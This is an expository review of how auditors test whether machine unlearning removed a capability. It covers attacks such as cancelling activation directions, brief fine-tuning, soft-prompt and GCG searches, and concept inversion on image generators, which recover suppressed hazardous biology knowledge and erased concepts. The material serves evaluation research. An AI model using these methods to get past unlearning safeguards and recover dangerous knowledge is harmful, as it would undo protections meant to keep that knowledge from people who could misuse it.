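# Searching a model's inputs to test whether an unlearned capability is gone

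## What it means for a capability to be gone, and where an auditor can look

Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge or a skill from an AI model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Developers have two main reasons to want this. People can demand the deletion of their personal data under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and some knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, could help someone do great harm. In both cases, someone has to check whether the unlearning worked.

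In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, an openly available language model with seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It answered 65.5% correctly. After they applied their own unlearning method, first named CUT and now known as RMU, the score fell to 29.3%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

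After unlearning, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity, did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts got a larger model, Yi-34B, to answer test questions within 50 steps before unlearning. After unlearning, the model still produced gibberish when the same search had run for 2,500 steps and seven hours of computing.

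Suppose an official must now decide whether such a model is safe to release. The results so far are consistent with the knowledge being gone, but also with it remaining in the model where the quiz, the probes and this one prompt search did not reach it.

### Exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning

Any definition of "gone" involves up to three models. The original model is the one before unlearning. The unlearned model is the one after unlearning, which the auditor tests. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, which is the data to be forgotten. The retain set is the data whose influence should stay.

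Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition. Training involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), so the same data can yield many different models, each with some probability. Write D for the training data and F for the forget set. Unlearning is exact when it yields every possible model with the same probability as retraining would:

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

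This is a condition on whole distributions. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not meet it.

Approximate unlearning tolerates a gap between the two distributions, up to a stated limit. One common version borrows its yardstick from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

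Pr[unlearned model falls in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model falls in S] + δ

and the same again with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse.

Heuristic unlearning does not use a retrained model as its standard. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as a model that declines to generate the unwanted content, much as ordinary safety training aims at refusals. RMU is an example. It adjusts the weights so that hazardous text produces different activity inside the model, while a penalty keeps the activity on Wikipedia text close to what it was. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough, so most of the original weights stay exactly as they were.

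### Matching a retrained model and being unable to do something

The retrained reference is not the right standard for every purpose, because a model can still produce content that was removed from its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but a few personal photographs that included the character were enough for it to respond to the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

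The same result can have more ordinary causes. Yoon and colleagues note that the deleted fact may also appear in a document that nobody asked to remove, in which case a perfectly retrained model will and should answer the question. Hazardous knowledge may also be reconstructed. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model without a particular chemical synthesis route may rebuild it from harmless chemistry in the retain set.

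A model can also fail to match a retrained model even though it discloses nothing. If it refuses every question on a topic, it behaves differently from a retrained model, which would attempt an answer and sometimes get it partly right. Somebody enforcing a deletion request needs to know whether the model matches a retrained one, because that standard concerns the influence of certain data. The official with the biology model needs to know whether any input that anyone might supply can make the model do X, and a retrained reference would not settle that, even if it were affordable.

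Suppression keeps a capability from appearing on ordinary inputs, while removal leaves nothing in the weights to recover. Bogen and colleagues observe that most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress outputs.

Six months after Li and colleagues published, the Zephyr model turned out to be a case of suppression. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the public RMU version on 1,273 biology questions. It scored 29.9% in their set-up, against 64.4% for the original model. Blind guessing would rarely land more than 2.5 points from 25%, so the unlearned model may have kept some knowledge, or the wording of some questions may help a guesser. For each layer, they calculated the average direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's activity, then cancelled it while the model ran. This raised accuracy to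 64.7% without changing any weights. Separately, briefly training the unlearned model on ten texts from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by construction, raised accuracy to 61.6%. One averaged direction per layer is unlikely to carry the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the answers were most likely in the weights throughout.

Yoon and colleagues grant that suppressing an answer is often enough when the goal is only to control what a system outputs. A company that serves its model through a text interface may need nothing more, provided the suppression holds against determined users. But once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the training on ten texts.

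### Four places to search

A language model handles a prompt in stages, and an auditor can intervene at each one. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents it. The embeddings pass through the layers of the network, and each layer computes new vectors, called activations, from the previous ones. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that govern this computation.

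| Place | What the auditor changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The text of the prompt | Black-box, or white-box if gradients guide the search |
| Embeddings | The input vectors, with the weights frozen | White-box: a way to feed in vectors, and gradients to tune them |
| Activations | The vectors between layers, while the model runs | White-box: permission to edit internal states |
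| Weights | The model itself, by brief further training | Grey-box if the developer offers fine-tuning, otherwise white-box |

The access labels here follow *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds partial views of the model's internals, such as output token probabilities, and in this scheme also covers fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access includes activations and gradients, which an optimiser uses to determine which way to move each number it adjusts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines grey-box access by partial visibility alone, and its definition does not mention fine-tuning. Because usage varies, an audit is clearer if it lists the operations the auditor could perform instead of using these labels.

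Outside evaluators mostly work with black-box access and have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a developer's own staff may have full access. So for a closed model, often only the developer, which has an interest in the result, can run the searches that reach deepest into the model.

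The embedding lookup table maps each token to one fixed vector, so every prompt of twenty tokens is also a point in the continuous space of twenty vectors. With a vocabulary of 32,000, about the size of Zephyr's, there are roughly 10^90 such prompts. Because that number is finite, the prompts take up none of the space's volume, and almost every point in the space corresponds to no text.

There is also no good way to turn an arbitrary vector back into text. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) relies on this to hide the content of prompts, since a vector that is not in the embedding table has no accurate translation into a token. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes a method that picks the nearest token for each vector. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), the result is "inscrutable gibberish" that loses the performance gain the vectors gave. The model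 receives only vectors from the table during training, so nothing has shaped its behaviour on the vectors between them.

The embedding space contains every text prompt of the given length, and an optimiser can move through it smoothly instead of jumping from word to word. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, search it with the weights frozen and no limit on how far the vectors may move from real tokens. But an input found this way may not correspond to any text a person could type, so it can be good evidence that knowledge remains in the weights without showing that a user could get at it.

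### The usual test beds

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. A model learns about all of them and must then forget 2, 10 or 20. Because these authors exist nowhere else, it is easy to train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto test bed for language models.

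**Who Is Harry Potter** is a version of the model Llama-2-7B that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned in 2023 to lose its associations with the Harry Potter books. It was meant to forget real knowledge that appears all over the web, so nobody can list the complete forget set.

**WMDP** is the benchmark that the quiz in the opening case comes from. Its first version had 4,157 questions on biological, cyber and chemical threats. They were written to test knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it, so that publishing them would do little harm. Researchers still use the benchmark regularly. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measures forgetting by accuracy on its biology and cybersecurity questions.

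**To erase an image concept**, researchers edit an image generator so that it stops drawing a named object, person or style. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and others that the most prominent of these edits only cut the link between a concept and its usual prompt.

### What a hit proves and what a miss leaves open

Write s(x) for the score that an unlearned model reaches under an intervention x, which might be a prompt, a set of vectors or a short burst of training. The claim that a capability is gone concerns the highest value of s over every possible x. A search tries only some of them, so

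highest s among the x tried ≤ highest s among all x

and the search result is a lower bound on the worst case. One genuine hit therefore refutes removal, however many attempts failed before it. ("Genuine" carries weight here, since a search can itself supply the answer that it appears to find.) A miss, short of a formal certificate that covers every input in some region, only limits how easily searches of the same kind and effort would succeed.

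A failed search can be weak evidence that a capability is gone. Li and colleagues ran their prompt search on one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and it failed. Łucki and colleagues changed the same algorithm's objective, placed the optimised text before the question instead of after it, and found a single prefix that raised the unlearned Zephyr model's score on the biology quiz to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues doubt that this result shows the model kept the knowledge, because a 100-token prefix could itself hold a good deal of information about the answers. Even so, the original failure was no longer much reason to think the capability was gone.

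Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the gap more systematically in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on the biology questions before unlearning, and tried eleven attacks on the resulting models. Five attacks searched for prompts. The other six tampered with the model, and they count changes to embeddings and activations as tampering, as well as changes to weights.

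| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who used only five prompt attacks would have passed the model treated with representation rerouting. TAR held up best of the eight methods, but the model treated with it often struggled to write fluently. Its result is therefore weak evidence of targeted removal, since general competence was lost along with the capability.

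### Failing to recite and lacking the skill

All of these scores count answers to questions about the target. Yoon and colleagues argue that such counts can mislead even when nobody attacks the model. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining without that set. By that standard, WMDP measures capability suppression, though most of the field uses the term more loosely. Yoon and colleagues' idea of a derived capability is more useful for auditing. A derived capability is a competence that comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it.

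Their main example is a model trained, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that a stronger model had written. The owner of those solutions demands their removal. The developer adjusts the model until it fails every problem in the disputed set, so the removal passes a test of recitation. Yet the model may still solve other hard problems better than it could have without the solutions, and that improvement was all that made the data valuable. The same problem is clearer with poisoned training data, because an attacker who plants examples to create a hidden trigger cares only whether the trigger works, not whether the model can repeat the examples.

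An auditor therefore has to decide what to search for before choosing a search tool. The text of a forgotten solution and the ability to produce new ones are different targets. To test for the ability, Yoon and colleagues recommend using fresh problems that share no prompts with the forget set and trying to bring the ability back through harmless further training.

They would compare both results with the retrained reference, or with the best available stand-in, such as a checkpoint saved before the disputed data went in. Retraining is the expensive part of their proposal and may be infeasible for a very large model. But the comparison is hard to do without, because if a model that never saw the solutions handles the fresh problems equally well, the skill that survives in the unlearned model is no sign that the unlearning failed.

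## Soft-prompt search in language models

A soft prompt is a short sequence of input vectors that an optimiser adjusts until a model produces a chosen text. Schwinn and colleagues proposed using soft prompts to examine unlearned models, and they knew of no earlier attempt to attack such models with optimised inputs.

### The algorithm

The auditor looks up the token embeddings of a question, such as "Who are Harry's two best friends?", and adds a few extra vectors after them. Schwinn and colleagues used 1, 5 or 20 extra vectors and started each one at the embedding of an exclamation mark. In Llama-2-7B, the model they used for their unlearning tests, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The search changes only the extra vectors, while the model's weights and the question's embeddings stay frozen.

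Next the auditor picks a target text y, which the model should produce after the question and the extra vectors. The model gives each token of the target a probability, given everything before it. The cross-entropy loss L adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂ | y₁) − log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) − …

L is zero when the model is certain to write the target and grows as the target becomes less likely. The optimiser uses its gradient, ∇L, to update the extra vectors:

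e(t+1) = e(t) − α × sign(∇L(F(x ‖ e(t)), y))

Here e(t) stands for the extra vectors after t steps, x for the embedded question, ‖ for joining the two, F for the model and α for the step size, which was 0.001. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so each step moves every number in all the extra vectors up or down by 0.001 at the same time. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent and several variants, and found the signed version the most stable.

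The researchers set no explicit limit on how far the vectors could move, because they wanted to know the model's worst behaviour. But the search ran for 100 steps, so its settings still kept every number in the vectors within 0.1 of its starting value.

During the search, the model is given the question, the current vectors and the target, and generates 100 tokens after them. The auditor checks whether those 100 tokens contain the right answer.

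### Why the target text matters

For TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues gave every question the same target, "Sure, the answer is". For their Harry Potter questions, they had GPT-4 write a separate affirmative opening for each question and checked by hand that none revealed the answer. With a target like this, the optimiser can only make the model more likely to start a cooperative reply. The loss contains nothing about Ron Weasley or Hermione Granger, so if the model goes on to name them, it either had retained the names or guessed them.

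If the target is the whole sentence "Harry's two best friends are Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger", the optimiser adjusts thousands of numbers to make the model output exactly that sentence. It may succeed even on a model that was never trained on the books.

Even when the target opening doesn't contain the answer, the opening itself could elicit it, since a model that dodges a bare question may complete a half-finished answer. An auditor can easily check this by supplying the opening without any optimised vectors.

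### Individual and universal prompts

An individual prompt is a set of vectors tuned for one question. A universal prompt is a single set tuned to lower the average loss over N questions:

minimise over e: (1/N) × Σ L(F(xᵢ ‖ e), yᵢ)

A universal soft prompt allows a stricter test, because the auditor can tune it on some questions and score it on others. Even if the targets contained answers, the prompt's vectors could not have stored answers to questions the optimiser never saw.

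Universal prompts also worked better than individual ones. Schwinn and colleagues think individual prompts overfit, so the vectors become very good at producing the opening of the answer but spoil the rest. Adding vectors made this worse. On the Harry Potter questions, universal prompts of 1 and 5 vectors did equally well, and 20 vectors did worse.

### The Harry Potter test

GPT-4 wrote the 55 short-answer questions in the Harry Potter test. A reply counted as correct if it contained certain keywords. The original model, Llama-2-7B, answered 19 correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned version, Who Is Harry Potter, answered two. When asked without any attack who Harry Potter's best friends are, the unlearned version named "Sarah and Tom".

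| Model and method | Correct at least once |
|---|---|
| Original model, one try | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one try | 3.6% |
| Unlearned, individual prompts of one vector | 25.5% |
| Unlearned, universal prompt of one vector | 30.9% |
| Unlearned, repeated sampling without soft prompts | 27.8% |
| Unlearned, soft prompts and repeated sampling combined | 38.2% |

Most of these figures are cumulative success rates, a measure that Schwinn and colleagues introduced. They argue that if information is sensitive enough to delete, a model should not reveal it on the twentieth attempt any more than on the first. For n questions with m responses each, the cumulative success rate is

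CU = (1/n) × Σ δᵢ

where δᵢ is 1 if the correct answer to question i appears in at least one of its m responses, and 0 otherwise.

Counting a question as answered if any try succeeds suits a worst-case audit, but the result then depends on the number of tries. On a quiz with four options per question, random guessing over 20 tries would find the right answer to 99.7% of the questions. Free-form answers are much harder to guess, but extra tries still raise the chance of success. In one reply about the name of the three-headed dog, the attacked model produced a series of emojis and eventually "Fluffy", which counted as a success.

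The number of tries also weakens the paper's main comparison, in which the attacked model scores 30.9%, close to the original's 34.5%. The attacked model had many tries at each question, while the original had one. The preprint describes scoring the attacked model after each of 100 steps and the published version describes 20 evenly spaced checks, but both report the same percentages. The soft-prompt figures in the table also count text decoded from the model's intermediate layers, not only the last one. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so 100 scored steps would produce 3,200 candidate texts for each question. When only the last layer's output counted, the universal prompt reached 25.5%. A fair comparison would run the same search on the original model, which would probably then score well above 34.5%.

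### Repeated sampling as a baseline

Schwinn and colleagues were surprised by how well a much simpler method did. They asked the unlearned model each question 100 times with no soft prompt, drawing every token at random from the ten likeliest. The outcome depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At 0.1 the cumulative success rate was 7.3%, at 1 it was 23.6%, and at 2 it reached 27.8% before falling to 9.1% at 10. (They chose the best temperature on the same 55 questions, which flatters this baseline a little.)

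So an auditor without access to gradients could have found nearly as much as with the universal prompt. The soft prompts were more efficient per try. When they triggered the affirmative opening, 9.7% of attempts gave a correct answer, compared with 3.6% of the random samples.

The leftover knowledge was also concentrated in a minority of questions. If every question had the average 3.6% chance of success on each independent try, 100 tries would have found the answer to about 97% of the questions, but they found it for only 27.8%.

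Schwinn and colleagues then tested universal prompts on unseen questions. With a one-vector prompt tuned on a quarter of the questions, the model answered 12 of the remaining 42 (28.6%). With one tuned on half the questions, it answered 5 of the remaining 28 (17.9%). They suggest that less tuning data gives better prompts, but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 12 correct answers cannot have come from the targets, so they are the paper's best evidence that the unlearned model retained information about Harry Potter. They are weaker evidence that the soft prompt was needed to extract it, because repeated sampling did about as well.

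### The TOFU test

For TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the fictional authors and then tried to make it forget 1% of the data. They used gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set, and gradient difference, which also keeps the loss low on the retain set. They scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer.

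| Unlearning method | Ordinary prompt | Soft prompts | Universal prompt on unseen questions, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.51 to 0.54 | 0.52 |

The vectors roughly doubled the scores, and universal prompts did almost as well on unseen questions as on the ones used for tuning. But word overlap is a loose measure of knowledge. TOFU's reference answers are full sentences that often repeat the question's wording, so a fluent wrong answer also earns a fair score. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) note in their comparison of twelve unlearning methods, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, that gradient ascent can make a model collapse. Part of the rise could therefore come from the model writing coherent sentences about authors again, but with the wrong facts.

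TOFU provides an easy control, because Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning has never been trained on TOFU's fictitious authors. Its score under the same universal prompt would show how much overlap with the reference answers fluency alone can produce.

### Forcing an answer the auditor already has

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) sharply criticized soft-prompt audits in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, after making the opposite choice of target. They used the complete answer as the target and counted how many vectors it took to force the model to write it. They reasoned that if unlearning works, the answer should be harder to force out of the unlearned model than out of the original.

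They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with seven unlearning methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, training on refusals, knowledge distillation, negative preference optimisation (which trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable), and two combinations of these. The forget set was a tenth of TOFU. For each question they ran an optimiser for up to 3,000 steps. If it failed, they doubled the number of soft-prompt vectors, up to 16, and they repeated the whole procedure five times. The search was far more powerful than Schwinn and colleagues', with thirty times as many steps and a nominal step size five times as large.

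| Model | Vectors needed, Llama-2 | Vectors needed, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Trained on TOFU, before unlearning | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| After unlearning, range of the seven averages | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. About three vectors were enough whether a model had unlearned the authors, still retained what it had learned about them, or had never been trained on them. In Llama-3, the model trained on the authors needed slightly more vectors than the one never trained on them. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

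They also tried Who Is Harry Potter, where the search used an average of 4.1 to 6.5 vectors, depending on the prompt format. In a chat format, the model gave all the supposedly unlearned information in response to questions they had reworded by hand. They concluded that this model is a poor benchmark despite its popularity. Their finding also fits the success of plain repeated sampling on the same model, since its unlearning was so shallow that almost any persistent method would have recovered the information.

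Chen and colleagues then removed the question and set random strings of characters as targets. Such a string almost certainly never occurred in the training data, and its earlier characters don't help predict the later ones. One vector could make the model write 150 random characters, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten vectors could produce over 400. Some runs stalled and had to be restarted from a different random starting point, but never more than ten times for any string. The team stopped at ten vectors because of limited compute, so 400 characters is not an upper limit.

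Their explanation is that this kind of search is an extreme form of prompt tuning, a standard method for adapting a model by training a few input vectors while leaving its weights unchanged. Prompt tuning normally fits the vectors to many examples of a task. Because this search fits them to a single sentence, it is unsurprising that the model can then write that sentence.

### How far the criticism reaches

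The random strings show that when an auditor forces a model to produce a known text, this is not evidence that the text was in the weights. This conclusion needs no statistics and applies to any unlearning method.

Chen and colleagues also rely on t-tests, which add much less evidence. They compared every pair of models with the same architecture and found no significant difference in the number of vectors needed to force the answers. The pair closest to a significant difference was the Llama-2 model trained to refuse, which needed 3.40 vectors on average, and the model before unlearning, which needed 2.95 (p = 0.509). Given the standard deviations, that p-value implies about 46 observations per model and a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 fewer vectors to 1.8 more after unlearning. The data are therefore compatible with unlearning having increased the number of vectors needed by 60%.

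The number of observations is puzzling because a tenth of TOFU is 400 questions. If each question had counted as one observation, the same averages and standard deviations would have given a p-value of about 0.05.

The number of vectors is also a coarse measure. It can only be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and a strong enough optimiser reduces it to one or two for any model, so a somewhat more resistant model would score about the same as the others. The number of steps needed with a single vector might distinguish between these models.

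More importantly, none of these experiments used a universal prompt. Chen and colleagues tuned a separate prompt for each question and gave the optimiser the answer. Schwinn and colleagues withheld the answers and, in their stricter test, scored the prompt on questions not used in tuning. The fact that vectors can store one known sentence does not mean they can produce the unknown answers to 42 other questions. A universal prompt may still make a model more talkative or better at guessing, so audits that use one also need a never-trained control.

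The published version of the paper keeps the preprint's title but is more cautious. In the abstract of the February preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that soft prompts "are an inadequate tool" for auditing. In the November 2025 version, they wrote that soft prompts "can be" inadequate in a "strong auditor setting" and must be used carefully. By then, *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, had already repeated the stronger claim, reporting that soft-prompt attacks cannot reliably audit unlearning because they can generate knowledge the model has never seen.

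Chen and colleagues also note that their search works only for someone who already knows the answer. They suspect, but did not test, that knowing part of the answer might be enough. That would matter for a person who roughly remembers a dangerous procedure and wants the model to fill in the rest.

### Searching over real text

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard way to search for adversarial prompts made of real tokens. It can use the same loss as a soft-prompt search, but it has to swap whole tokens instead of making small changes to their embeddings. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would lower the loss, tries a sample of them and keeps the best.

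GCG is slower and weaker than soft-prompt search because it is limited to real tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that this weakness could be an advantage in an audit, because a search that has difficulty forcing arbitrary text is less likely to produce a passage the model no longer retains. But GCG takes so much computation that people often use it to force only the beginning of a reply, in the hope that the model will continue. Chen and colleagues consider it unclear whether this would bring out a specific unlearned passage. Prompts made of real text can also supply information that seems to come from the model, since Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prefix can carry roughly 1,500 bits.

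The choice of target matters here too. Standard GCG had a poor record against methods such as RMU, so *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the enhanced version that Łucki and colleagues developed. This version uses the original model as a teacher instead of pushing the unlearned model towards a fixed opening. To run it, an auditor needs access to the original model, which an outside evaluator may not have.

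A GCG success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports that the attack on Harry Potter knowledge succeeded in 100% of cases against a model unlearned with negative preference optimisation, 40% against one unlearned with a related preference method, and 0% against one unlearned with gradient ascent. The rate was also 0% against the base model, which had undergone no unlearning. So the 100% rate cannot measure how much of the original knowledge the attack recovered, and the 0% rate for gradient ascent does not show that this method removed more knowledge than the others.

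*Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes closer to supplying the missing control. Its models were trained on data filtered to exclude material related to biological threats, so they never learned most of the target knowledge. On average, they resisted universal GCG prompts better than models protected after training by circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind unwanted outputs. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt contained worked examples. A model can learn from examples in its prompt even if its training data excluded the subject, and an auditor who saw only the worked-example result might mistake this for leftover knowledge.

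Searches can also work without gradients, using text that a user could type. To and Le, in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, generated text suffixes automatically and found that models considered successfully unlearned still leaked details of the books. *REBEL* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only send questions and read replies. It uses an evolutionary search to rewrite harmless questions and find the versions that leak most, scored from 0 (no leak) to 1 (the hidden answer is disclosed).

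### What recent papers report

Soft prompts remain on the list of recognised tests. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, includes them among the attacks that can recover hidden knowledge. Papers that introduce new unlearning methods tend to report other tests:

| Paper | Tests on the input | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) | Spanish and Russian translations, jailbreak prompts | Small drops in unlearning quality |
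| *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) | Changed question formats, three translations, three jailbreak wrappers | Suppression persists |
| *BLADE* (2026) | Paraphrases, jailbreak templates, GCG suffixes | Best or competitive in each category |

Translations and fixed templates are weak searches because they do not adapt to the model under test. GCG does adapt, and *BLADE* lists it among its black-box attacks, although the standard algorithm needs gradients.

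Fan and colleagues list twelve unlearning methods in their summary table, only five of which had been tested with input attacks in earlier work. They ran enhanced GCG against all twelve, using Llama-3-8B and the WMDP questions. ELM, which trains a model to answer like a novice, showed almost no resistance. The attack barely weakened IDK+AP, a refusal-based method, but IDK+AP ranked last for balancing forgetting with general usefulness. Gradient difference and negative preference optimisation resisted the attack better than RMU, possibly because, like TAR, they had damaged the models' ability to write.

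The recent work most similar to a soft-prompt audit tests for memorised training data. In *CoSPED*, Yang, Fok and Thing (2026) tuned soft prompts to make models reproduce passages from their training data and reached an extraction rate of 65.2%. After they edited the model's weights as a defence, the rate fell to 1.6%. Such a drop is more reassuring if the search is run afresh on the edited model, because prompts tuned to one set of weights may stop working on another.

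Changing the weights is still a harder test than searching the inputs. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found relearning substantially more aggressive than its prompt-based attacks on TOFU. *BLADE* withstood all its input tests but did worse once an attacker could fine-tune the model on the forgotten data.

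## Embedding inversion, which works back from an output to an input

Embedding inversion starts from pictures of something an image generator should no longer draw, and solves for an input that makes the model produce those pictures or similar ones. An auditor usually has such pictures, but not the target text that a soft-prompt search needs. Most of this work concerns text-to-image models, where researchers call unlearning "concept erasure".

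### The two inputs of a diffusion model

The usual test model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A random number generator supplies the seed, a 4 × 64 × 64 grid of numbers (16,384 in all) that looks like pure noise. A network called the denoiser then uses the prompt's vectors to estimate how much of the grid is noise, and the sampler removes some of that noise. These two steps repeat, often 50 times, and then a decoder expands the finished grid into a picture.

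To train the denoiser, developers compress a real picture into a grid of the same size, add noise ε that they know exactly, and penalise wrong guesses about it:

loss = average of ‖ε − D(z, t, c)‖²

Here z is the noisy grid, t the noise level, c the prompt's vectors and D the denoiser's guess. With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt and seed always give the same picture. An auditor can therefore search for a word or a seed that brings the concept back.

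### Learning a new word

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, searched for words. Their method, Concept Inversion, adds a made-up word to the vocabulary of the unlearned model and gives it a vector v. The made-up word goes into prompts such as "A photo of a [word]", and the search minimises the training loss again, but this time the weights stay frozen and only v changes:

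v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − D(z, t, c(v))‖²

The average runs over the example pictures, the noise and the noise levels. If v helps the denoiser separate noise from pictures of garbage trucks, then v contains information about garbage trucks. Pham and colleagues used six example pictures for an art style and 30 for an object, and ran 1,000 steps on one graphics chip. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) used 5,000 steps per case, which took about 1.1 hours.

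The researchers attacked seven erasure methods, which were, to their knowledge, all those published for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. For ten kinds of object, they used an image classifier to check whether the generated pictures showed the object.

| Erasure method | Prompt with the object's name | Prompt with the learned word |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.9% | not reported |
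| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |

Across the seven methods, the learned words raised the average from 9.9% to 57.9%. For art styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture matched the style of five real works. The average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

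Safe Latent Diffusion and Negative Prompt leave the weights unchanged and steer each denoising step away from the concept. The concept must therefore still be in the model, so finding an input that produces it reveals nothing new about removal, but these methods are useful for testing the search itself. The standard loss failed against Negative Prompt, and ran into a similar problem with Safe Latent Diffusion, until Pham and colleagues built the steering into the loss. An auditor using the standard loss would have failed to find a concept that was still in the model.

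Pham and colleagues overstate their results when they write that their attack can fully circumvent all seven methods. Against Forget-Me-Not, the learned words produced no recognisable churches or English springer spaniels and almost no chain saws (0.2%). Against Selective Amnesia, they produced chain saws in 2% of pictures. The researchers do say that the search sometimes failed, and that the models on which it failed could also produce poor pictures of unrelated things.

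### The case for an input filter

Pham and colleagues inferred from these results that the erasure methods probably act as input filters. On this account, the methods block the concept's name and related phrases, but the concept stays in the weights and a different input vector can still produce it. The developers had tested their methods mainly on those names and phrases, so they would not have noticed that the concept remained.

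The learned words also work in the original model. For example, a vector learned on a model with Van Gogh's style removed made the original Stable Diffusion produce images in that style. The vector would probably have failed there if it had exploited some quirk of the unlearned weights. The learned words also worked in new scenes about as well as they do in the original model, so they did more than reproduce the example pictures.

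Alternatively, the vector may describe the concept to a model that no longer has it. A vector that encoded thick, swirling brushstrokes in blue and yellow would work in both models, because both can paint brushstrokes. Two results suggest that the example pictures contributed information. Raters scored pictures made with learned words higher for style than the original model's pictures. The original model also drew recognisable cassette players only 6.4% of the time, while the learned word produced them 9.4% of the time under Negative Prompt.

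To address this objection, Pham and colleagues ran two checks on models that had undergone no erasure. First, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without zeros, and searched for an embedding that would make each model produce a zero. Second, they compared film characters that are common in a large public collection of training images, such as Sonic, with characters that are rare or absent, such as Spider-Man 2099. In both checks, the search did markedly worse on the concept that was rare or missing in the training data. This supports their inference. However, they report sample pictures but no success rates, so it is unclear how close to 57.9% a model never trained on images of the objects could have come.

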